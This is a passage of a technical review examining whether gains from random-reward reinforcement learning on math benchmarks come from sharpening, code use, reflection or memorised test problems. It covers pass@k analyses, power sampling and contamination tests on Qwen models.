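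All these methods can detect reflection before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and its answers already included phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". Nearly all the other base models they tested also showed some reflection. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B seldom reflected, and did so much less often than a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Even so, the pretrained model's internal activations differed between reflective passages and others. Shao and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues' *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) among the work suggesting that reinforcement learning triggers existing abilities.

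Reinforcement learning often makes reflection more common. *SRPO* (2025) describes a large training run on mathematics and programming in which the model did little checking early on, then gradually did more reflection, correction and backtracking. In Wang and colleagues' runs on single problems, reflection words became more frequent, especially after about step 1,250. But in their run on 1,209 problems, these words became slightly rarer and accuracy was almost the same as with single-problem training, so the gain does not require more reflection.

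It is less clear whether accuracy rose at the same time as reflection. In the run on the sail problem, average accuracy on six tests rose by only 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, so most of the improvement came before reflection increased. In a run on a geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, which overlaps with the increase in reflection. Answers also became longer in this period, so the counted words had more chances to appear.

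Longer answers can result from the training algorithm itself. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages long wrong answers, which observers may mistake for deeper reasoning. Dividing by length shouldn't have this effect under random rewards, because a long answer is equally likely to be rewarded or penalized, and the weakened rewards and penalties cancel on average.

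### Whether reflection makes answers more accurate

Liu and colleagues found more reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in its base model, but answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *ReflCtrl* (2025) sampled ten answers per question from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found that accuracy fell as the share of reflective steps rose. The model reflects more on difficult questions, which it also gets wrong more often, so this doesn't show that reflection causes mistakes.

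This effect can make reflection appear harmful overall even when it helps on both easy and hard questions. Suppose a model reflects on 10% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and reflection raises its accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 30% to 40% on hard ones. If half the questions are easy, answers with reflection are right about 48% of the time and answers without it about 72%.

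The comparison between answers with and without code has the same weakness. The interventions on code partly overcome it by changing the model's behaviour on a fixed set of problems. *ReflCtrl* proposes a similar intervention for reflection. It finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to reflection and shifts the activations along it during generation. This method could show whether the same model does better on the same questions when it reflects more.

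*First Try Matters* (2025) instead varied the amount of reflection in the training data, by cutting off example solutions after a set number of reflections and fine-tuning models on them. Models trained on solutions with more reflections became more accurate and wrote longer answers. But many reflections in such solutions only confirm an answer already reached. The study suggests that the extra text improves the model's first answer by showing it more ways to solve a problem, rather than teaching it to correct mistakes. If so, reflective training data can raise accuracy even when the reflections in the model's own answers contribute little to it.

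The evidence that random rewards work through reflection is much weaker than the evidence that they work through code. The increases in reflection described above come from training with informative rewards. Clipping should also favour code over reflection, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code in most of its answers, while reflection is usually uncommon in base models. This is uncertain because clipping acts on individual tokens, and a word such as "wait" may be likely in certain places even if few answers contain it. Shao and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could count reflection in the models' answers without repeating the training.

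## Tests of sharpening by repeated sampling

Training with random rewards is distribution sharpening if it only makes the model's existing outputs more frequent, whether it works through code, reflection or some other habit. Researchers can test for this without knowing which habit became more common. One test is to sharpen the original model directly and compare its scores with those of trained models. Another is to give the original model many attempts at each problem and see whether it can already solve the problems the trained model solves.

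### Raising probabilities to a power

The usual formal version of sharpening raises the probability of every output to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, this is the squaring from the earlier example, in which a correct answer's probability fell from 0.3 to 0.24, with wrong answers at 0.5 and 0.2. If the answer at 0.5 is correct instead, its probability rises to $0.25/0.38 \approx 0.66$, where 0.38 is the sum of the three squares. On a test with one question of each kind, average accuracy rises from 40% to about 45%, because the second question gains more than the first loses.

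A short derivation from the definition shows when accuracy rises. Let $A$ be the probability of a correct output under $p_\alpha$. Then

$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha}=A(1-A)\Big(\mathbb{E}[\log p\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[\log p\mid\text{wrong}]\Big)$$

where both averages are under $p_\alpha$. Sharpening a little more helps on a question if the correct outputs have a higher average log-probability than the wrong ones. Average accuracy on a test rises if these rates add up to more than zero over all its questions. The factor $A(1-A)$ is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and below 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time, so questions on which the model is undecided count most.

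Sharpening can at first raise the probability of a correct answer even if it isn't the most likely one. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the correct answer has 0.35, and 25 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the correct answer's probability to 0.43, because the two leading answers take nearly all the probability of the others. Using a power of 4 instead gives 0.37, and a power of 8 gives 0.26. Accuracy rises and then falls as sharpening continues, much as it did in the entropy-minimisation runs that peaked after about ten steps.

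### Tokens, responses and strategies

Sharpening can be applied to each token or to whole responses, and its effect depends on which is chosen. Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this is different from applying the formula above to whole responses.

An example adapted from theirs shows that sharpening individual tokens and sharpening whole solutions can have opposite effects. Suppose a model can write three solutions to a problem. One begins with token A and has a probability of 0.44, and the other two begin with token B and have probabilities of 0.28 each. Squaring the first token's probabilities and renormalising lowers A from 0.44 to 0.38, because B is the more likely first token. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole solutions raises A to 0.55, because the solution that starts with A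 is the most likely of the three. If the two solutions that start with B give the same final answer, that answer has a probability of 0.56, and sharpening over final answers would raise its probability.

Sharpening can also apply to strategies. Under random rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to 95.6%. Sharpening with a power of about 5 would produce this rise if the model had the same odds of using code on every question.

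Clipping acts on one token at a time, so the derivations for random rewards predict sharpening of the distribution over each next token. They don't imply that the most likely whole solution, or the most common final answer, gains probability.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of how a model could improve by training on its own outputs, which give it no new information. They propose that some of a model's knowledge is hard to reach by ordinary sampling. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be computationally intractable. Training can do some of this search in advance and store the result in the weights.

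In one version of their method, the reward is the log-probability of a response under the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from that model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

A weight of 1 gives a power of 2, and a weight of 1/3 gives a power of 4. So when the reward is the model's own confidence, reinforcement learning produces exactly the sharpened distribution defined above.

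A coin toss gives every response the same expected reward. Under the same objective, policies then differ only in their penalty, so the best policy is the untrained model. If random rewards sharpen a model, the cause must be how the algorithm updates the model, or chance, not the objective.

Huang and colleagues also show that sharpening is harder when the model's most likely response has a low probability. They measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is 0.001 on every question, the coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, the number of samples a sharpening algorithm needs grows in proportion to the coefficient, unless the algorithm can use additional structure in the model. A long mathematical solution can have a tiny probability even if it is the most likely response, so 16 rollouts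 per question would seldom include it. Random-reward training is therefore more likely to strengthen features that many responses share, such as a format or a way of starting, than to find the single most likely response.

Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. This method beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. The results were mixed when compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Some models did worse with more samples, either because their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness or because the method favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning.

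They then fine-tuned two models on responses selected in this way. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, compared with greedy decoding from the original model. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, but they still show that a model can improve by training on responses chosen only for their probability.

### Sharpening without training

Karan and Du went further and sampled from a sharpened model without changing its weights. Exact sampling from $p_\alpha$ would require the probability of every possible response, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two responses at a time. With $\alpha = 4$, their procedure works as follows:

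1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version or returns to the old one, at random, with odds that favour the more probable text.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

The probability of keeping a new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ is

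$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^4\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^4\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability that a rewrite of $y$ produces $y'$. If the two $q$ terms are equal, the program always keeps a version that is more probable, and keeps one that is half as probable 1 time in 16. The procedure never consults an answer key.

For comparison, Karan and Du trained the same models on MATH with GRPO, using Shao and colleagues' implementation. The table gives the scores on MATH-500.

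| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

With both Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO. It also beat GRPO on HumanEval, a programming test, with all three models. The largest margin, almost 60 points with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is misleading because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

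Low temperature alone produced most of the improvement on MATH-500. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, to 69.0%, compared with 25.2 points for power sampling. In the other study, the same model reached 70.8% after training with coin-toss rewards. The starting scores were almost identical, at 49.6% and 49.4%, but the comparison is fair only if both studies used the same prompt and sampled their starting scores in the same way. If they did, sampling likely tokens more often could explain nearly all of the gain from random rewards. Some of the benefit of low temperature may come from more readable answers.

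Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to sample from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster. The method matched or beat the original procedure in 13 of 16 model and test combinations. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few clustered positions where the model is uncertain. Elsewhere the next token is nearly certain, so sharpening changes little.

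The method works less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on past AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same power and number of rewrites. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, against 13.3% for greedy decoding. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and 1.1 points below greedy decoding. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a procedure that favours probable text can also favour repetition. The small or absent gains resemble Chen and colleagues' results with random rewards on past AIME problems.

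### What many attempts can reveal

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over problems. If one of four samples is correct, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

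Sharpening usually raises pass@1 and leaves pass@k at large $k$ unchanged or lower. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to one question a probability of 0.5 and two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.2. On a second question, it gives the correct answer 0.05 and a single wrong answer 0.95. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them raises average pass@1 from 27.5% to 33.0%. But the probability of the correct answer to the second question falls to 0.003, and average pass@64 drops from 98% to 58%.

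This pattern is common but not guaranteed. If the remaining 0.95 on the second question is split evenly among 95 wrong answers, squaring the probabilities raises the correct answer's probability from 5% to 21%, and pass@16 on that question rises from 56% to 98%. Karan and Du found a similar effect on MATH-500 with power sampling, which sharpens the distribution by design. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it had a higher pass@k than ordinary sampling until the two curves met at large $k$. A higher pass@k after training therefore doesn't rule out sharpening, especially at small $k$.

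Large values of $k$ create a different problem in mathematics, because a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly among them would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Programming tests are less vulnerable to this, because a guess will rarely pass a full set of checks.

### Whether true rewards widen a model's reach

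Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after training with true rewards on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when the number of attempts, $k$, was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at $k = 128$.

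They also tracked Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table includes results on 821 Omni-MATH problems that they held out from training. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
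|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the pass@1 improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely moved. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 on those problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. Early training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but as training continued, it stopped solving some of the harder ones even with 256 attempts.

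The starting models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. But their standard for validity may have been generous. One AIME solution that they publish as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. This weakens the evidence from AIME, but the curves also cross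 in the programming results, which are much harder to explain by luck.

Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. Raising the temperature would have completely undone a purely token-level sharpening, so training must also have changed which outputs were most likely.

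Pass@k can rise substantially after other kinds of training. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model outperformed the original at every $k$ tested. The text gave the model examples from a stronger system, whereas a verifier only scores each answer.

The loss of coverage may partly result from how GRPO distributes its updates. In a small simulation, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO preferentially reinforced solutions that were already probable. On harder versions of the task, pass@32 fell during training. An extra reward for unlikely correct solutions largely removed this preference and raised pass@32. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) found only a small gain in coverage from GRPO, but its simulations produced larger gains when the problems had fewer possible actions or no misleading cues. Where coverage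 was already improving, more training data increased the gain. These results suggest that narrower coverage is common with current methods but not inevitable.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that training can go beyond what repeated sampling finds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it solved in 3.9% of attempts before training. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

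The improvement is large, but it doesn't take the model beyond its original pass@k, because at a success rate of 3.9% per attempt, the untrained model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to suppress the answer almost completely, partial credit taught it some of the intermediate steps, but it never reached the answer. The experiment shows that detailed rewards can make a rare success common. Clay and colleagues' claim that the model found new solution paths rests on a qualitative reading of its outputs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum.

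*MAG* (2026) trained an agent to do tasks on websites and found that GRPO raised pass@6 from 14.4% to 21.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 13.2 points for the gain. The trained agent solved 21 tasks that the earlier version never did, and failed 9 that the earlier version had solved. *MAG* treats this as evidence against pure sharpening. But $k = 6$ is small, and Yue and colleagues' trained models also outperformed their base models at small $k$. The GRPO runs also included expert demonstrations, which could have taught the agent something new.

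In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), GRPO had almost no effect on accuracy. Before training, the model solved 90.7% of easy and medium problems within 16 attempts but only 53.4% with greedy decoding. An aggressive run raised the greedy score to 55.7%, a change within evaluation noise, and left pass@16 unchanged. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k leaves room for sharpening to help, but training doesn't always close the gap, even with correct rewards.

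### What carries over to random rewards

All these pass@k results come from training with rewards that depend on success. Such rewards can make a rare correct solution more common, while random rewards can do so only by chance. Since true rewards seldom widened coverage in these studies, there is little reason to expect random rewards to widen it. They might even narrow it faster, because clipping favours likely tokens and a random reward does nothing to keep rare correct solutions from becoming rarer.

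Clay and colleagues describe the effect of random rewards as sharpening, but they measured accuracy and entropy rather than pass@k. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, training on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy and kept its entropy low. Training on 10,000 varied requests from chatbot users raised its entropy at once, with little improvement on MATH and lower scores on AMC. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

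Clay and colleagues also use sharpening to explain why one model got much worse. After random-reward training on 100 mathematics problems, a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its entropy decreased slightly. Sharpening over final answers can't cause a fall that large. If a model averages 86% accuracy, it must give the correct answer a probability above one half on at least 72% of questions. Sharpening would raise that probability on all of them, so accuracy could not drop below 72%. The explanation also fails under greedy decoding, because sharpening each token's distribution leaves the top token, and hence the greedy answer, unchanged. The model may have drifted towards a bad format or strategy, but their figures don't identify one.

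Mao and colleagues leave the effect of random-reward training on pass@k to future work. They acknowledge that their models may only have learned a better decoding strategy, one that more reliably produces answers the models could already give.

The measurement would take fairly little compute, because Shao and colleagues have released their models. Sampling many attempts per problem would also reduce the influence of the weak default prompt, since a model that often fails to box its answer will usually box it in some of 256 attempts. MATH-500 would be a poor test, because untrained Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96.2% of it within 256 attempts, leaving only about 19 problems on which a trained model could show wider coverage. Harder programming problems would leave more room for improvement and make lucky answers rare. The comparison should also include the untrained model at several temperatures,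 since a lower temperature might reproduce the trained model's whole pass@k curve.

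## Tests on problems the model cannot have memorised

Sharpening can raise a model's score whether the model worked out its favoured answers or memorised them. *Reasoning or Memorization*, a July 2025 paper from a group based mainly at Fudan University, argues that memorisation explains the gains from random rewards. Qwen's developers pretrain their models on up to 36 trillion tokens collected largely from the web, where some code repositories store test problems with their official solutions. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on those pages, random rewards might make it recall memorised answers more often without improving its reasoning.

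The researchers compared this explanation with another, that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any update. They first reproduced the original result on MATH-500, where random rewards and incorrect labels both clearly raised the model's accuracy. They then looked for signs of memorisation and tested whether random rewards still helped on problems newer than the model.

### Completing truncated problems

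The completion test gives a model the first part of a test problem and checks whether it can write the rest word for word. The model gets no chat template and takes the most likely token at each step. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many values of $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ the $n$th power of a whole number. Given the first 40% of the text, which stops before $2^{24}$ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then reached the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B instead wrote a question about divisors.

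Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When given only the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reproduced the rest in 39.2% of cases. Short endings are easier to guess, and Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8% of the problems when only the last 20% was missing.

The researchers also counted how often a model's continuation contained the right answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

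| Test | Problems | Rest reproduced from first 60% | Right answer from full problem | Right answer from first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after the model's release, and the model completed none of their problems. Averaged over 16 sampled answers, hiding 40% of each question lowered accuracy from 18.3% to 14.6% on AIME 2024 and from 6.9% to 0.8% on AIME 2025. The small drop on the 2024 exam suggests memorisation, because a model would need the missing text to work out the answers.

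*Reasoning or Memorization* contrasts Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6% on truncated MATH-500 problems with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. That contrast is weak evidence of memorisation, because Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same setting. Its instruction-tuned version is a better comparison. It answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, keeping about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters. Some truncated problems can evidently be answered without memorisation, but far too few to explain Qwen's score.

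A model can also fail the completion test on problems it has seen. Qwen3-8B-Base reproduced 32.0% of the MATH-500 endings, but Qwen3-8B, which was trained further after pretraining, reproduced only 5.8%. That training presumably made the model less likely to continue a question instead of answering it.

The evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on much of MATH-500 is therefore strong. But it comes from tests of the model before random-reward training, so it doesn't show that the extra correct answers after that training were memorised.

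### Training on fresh arithmetic

To test that step, the researchers wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic problems. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then repeatedly joins two shorter expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, until the expression has the required number of steps. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

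$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. A verifier that demanded an exact match would almost never give a reward, so the researchers used a graded one. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, it is

$$r = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,586 earns almost 1, and an answer of 8,500, which is 1% too low, earns about 0.495. The published curves show this reward, so they measure how close the answers are and not how many are right.

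The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems, and separately on 700 ten-step problems, and tested each model on the 300 left over.

| Reward | Result on fresh arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Correct (the graded reward) | Steady gains, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model |
| Random | Unstable, with small gains at five steps that fade at ten |
| Incorrect majority answers | Much the same as random |
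| Inverted (1 minus the correct reward) | Rapid collapse |

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never scored above the best of its own 16 attempts, even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards took it below its starting score. The AAAI 2026 version of *Reasoning or Memorization* accepts that Qwen is the stronger model at mathematics, but concludes that this can't be why random rewards help, because the gains disappear when memorised answers are no use.

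### Whether arithmetic is a fair test

That conclusion is too strong, because the arithmetic experiment changed the kind of training problem as well as the chance that the model had seen the problems before. The original runs trained on DeepScaleR, a varied collection of mathematics problems, while these trained on arithmetic expressions. Random rewards can only strengthen what a model writes during training, and a model writes different things when evaluating an expression than when solving a DeepScaleR problem. A cleaner experiment would train on DeepScaleR as before and change only the test problems.

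Arithmetic is also a poor test of code reasoning. In a word problem, writing a program can help the model decide what to calculate. An arithmetic expression already specifies the whole calculation, so translating it into Python adds nothing. Since the code never runs, a one-line program may even lead the model to guess the result instead of working through the steps. Writing code more often could therefore raise the model's scores on new word problems without raising them on RandomCalculation.

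Sharpening in general should also help less here, because the model has low confidence in many digits of the long decimal answers to ten-step expressions. Random rewards could therefore fail on such problems even if memorisation did not contribute to the gains on MATH-500.

New word problems are a fairer test, but the results on them are less clear-cut. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found a marginal improvement on LiveMathBench after training with spurious rewards. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute this to better formatting and existing abilities, not to memory, so they accept that part of the effect carries over to new problems. Shao and colleagues' small gains on AIME 2025 are consistent with this explanation. Both tests are much harder for this model than MATH-500, so the sizes of the gains are hard to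 compare.

A better test would use MATH-500 problems rewritten with different numbers but about the same difficulty. Memorised answers would then be wrong, while code, readable formatting and less repetition would help as much as before. If random rewards still raised accuracy by about 20 points on the rewritten problems, memorised answers could not be the main cause of the gain.

### Comparing the text before and after training

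For a second kind of evidence, *Reasoning or Memorization* compares the wording of the model's answers before and after training. It uses ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Five-step arithmetic | Ten-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
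| Incorrect majority answers | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The model's answers changed much less on MATH-500 than on arithmetic, and its token probabilities also changed less. The researchers take this as a sign that spurious rewards retrieve memorised solutions rather than encourage existing habits such as code reasoning. They add that correct rewards changed the text more because they help the model find new ways to solve problems.

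The comparison lacks a baseline for how much two of the untrained model's answers to the same problem differ. On a ten-step problem they may already differ a lot, since one early slip changes every later number. Random rewards also train this model more slowly than correct rewards do, which could explain why they change the text less. The averages cover every problem, including the many that the model got right both times. If training replaced failed attempts with remembered solutions, the text should have changed most on the newly solved problems, so the scores on those problems would be more informative.

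### How clipping could favour recall

The Fudan group treats contamination and clipping as compatible explanations. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper clipping limit, so clipping never blocks an increase. They argue that random updates to a token with a probability of 0.5 mostly stay inside the clipping window and have little net effect. They then measured the probabilities of the numbers in the model's answers to 100 problems from each set. On MATH-500 these were consistently high before and after training, while on ten-step arithmetic they were more scattered and 0.5 was typical. Clipping would therefore favour the numbers in MATH-500 answers but not the results of new arithmetic problems.

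A model can assign a number a high probability without having memorised it. For example, any competent model will give 4 a probability near 1 after "−1 + 5 =". Such easy steps are common in MATH-500 solutions but rare in RandomCalculation solutions.

The gain is also hard to explain on this argument. If the answers were already highly probable, training could not make them much more probable. The researchers reply that the model lacked the answer format, which they say had a low probability, and that it gave its stored answers once it learned the format. But clipping works against unlikely text, so it can't explain how the model learned an unlikely format. This is less of a problem if the format was fairly likely from the start. Shao and colleagues could read an answer in most of the untrained model's responses, so clipping might well have strengthened the habit of boxing answers. But then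 part of the gain would come from putting answers in a readable form, whether the model remembered them or worked them out.

### Looking for recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, published at ICML 2026, looks for the recall mechanism inside the network. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. It calls a problem leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and stable if the model got it right both times. These labels don't establish that the model had seen a problem, because an answer can also become correct when the model starts writing code or putting its answer in the answer box.

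The paradox concerns perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\frac{1}{P(Y\mid X)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens in turn. During training, the perplexity of correct MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers interpret this as the model gaining a shortcut from the question to a stored answer while its general grasp of the text weakens. But they tracked checkpoints trained on incorrect labels, which favour some answers over others, so random rewards may not have the same effect. Answer perplexity would also fall if the model simply got better at solving the problems.

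The repeat of the completion test is more convincing. On newly solved MATH-500 problems, the trained model reproduced more of the missing text than the untrained one and gave the right answer more often. It showed no such improvement on LiveMathBench. Better formatting or more use of code wouldn't obviously help a model fill in the missing part of a question, so spurious rewards probably do strengthen recall.

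The researchers used path patching to locate the recall. This method copies internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one and measures how much of the improvement carries over. Copying from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks widely thought to store a model's factual knowledge, reproduced more of the improvement than copying from the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The effect remained strong up to layers 18–20 of the model's 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers propose that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval and that later layers adapt to the signal. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations also separated leaked from stable problems best at layer 20.

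One MATH-500 problem has been presented as an obvious leak and used to illustrate retrieval. The solution to $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ has the form $a < x < b$, and the task is to find $a+b$. In one attempt, the model works through the algebra, gets $-1 < x < 5$ and correctly answers 4. In another, it writes a program that fails to add 1 to the upper bound, and answers 3. The visible text looks like ordinary working in the first attempt and a slip in the second. The internal evidence is more suggestive of retrieval, since several late layers still favoured 4 during the failed attempt. The model might have retrieved that answer from memory, but the question is short enough that it might also have computed it in parallel.

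### Interventions on the proposed mechanism

The researchers then replaced the trained MLP weights in selected layers with the original ones.

| Model | Leaked MATH-500 problems | Leaked Minerva problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18–20 to their untrained weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 on Minerva. Accuracy on stable problems barely changed. These layers contribute to the new correct answers, but they don't produce the improvement alone. With the trained weights kept only in layers 18–22, accuracy on the Minerva problems was 46%, below the untrained model's 50%.

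The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. By definition, the untrained model should have failed all the leaked problems, but it solved 78% of those from MATH-500. The two measurements must have differed in prompt, sampling or some other setting. The model could already solve most of these problems before training, and the "leaked" label seems to depend partly on luck or format.

Minerva is also an odd choice of contaminated test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the untrained model completed only 0.4% of them, much like Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* chose Minerva and MATH-500 because spurious rewards changed their scores most. It reports that completions of newly solved Minerva problems improved after training. Still, the untrained model shows little sign of having seen Minerva, so a large gain on it is evidence against contamination as the whole explanation.

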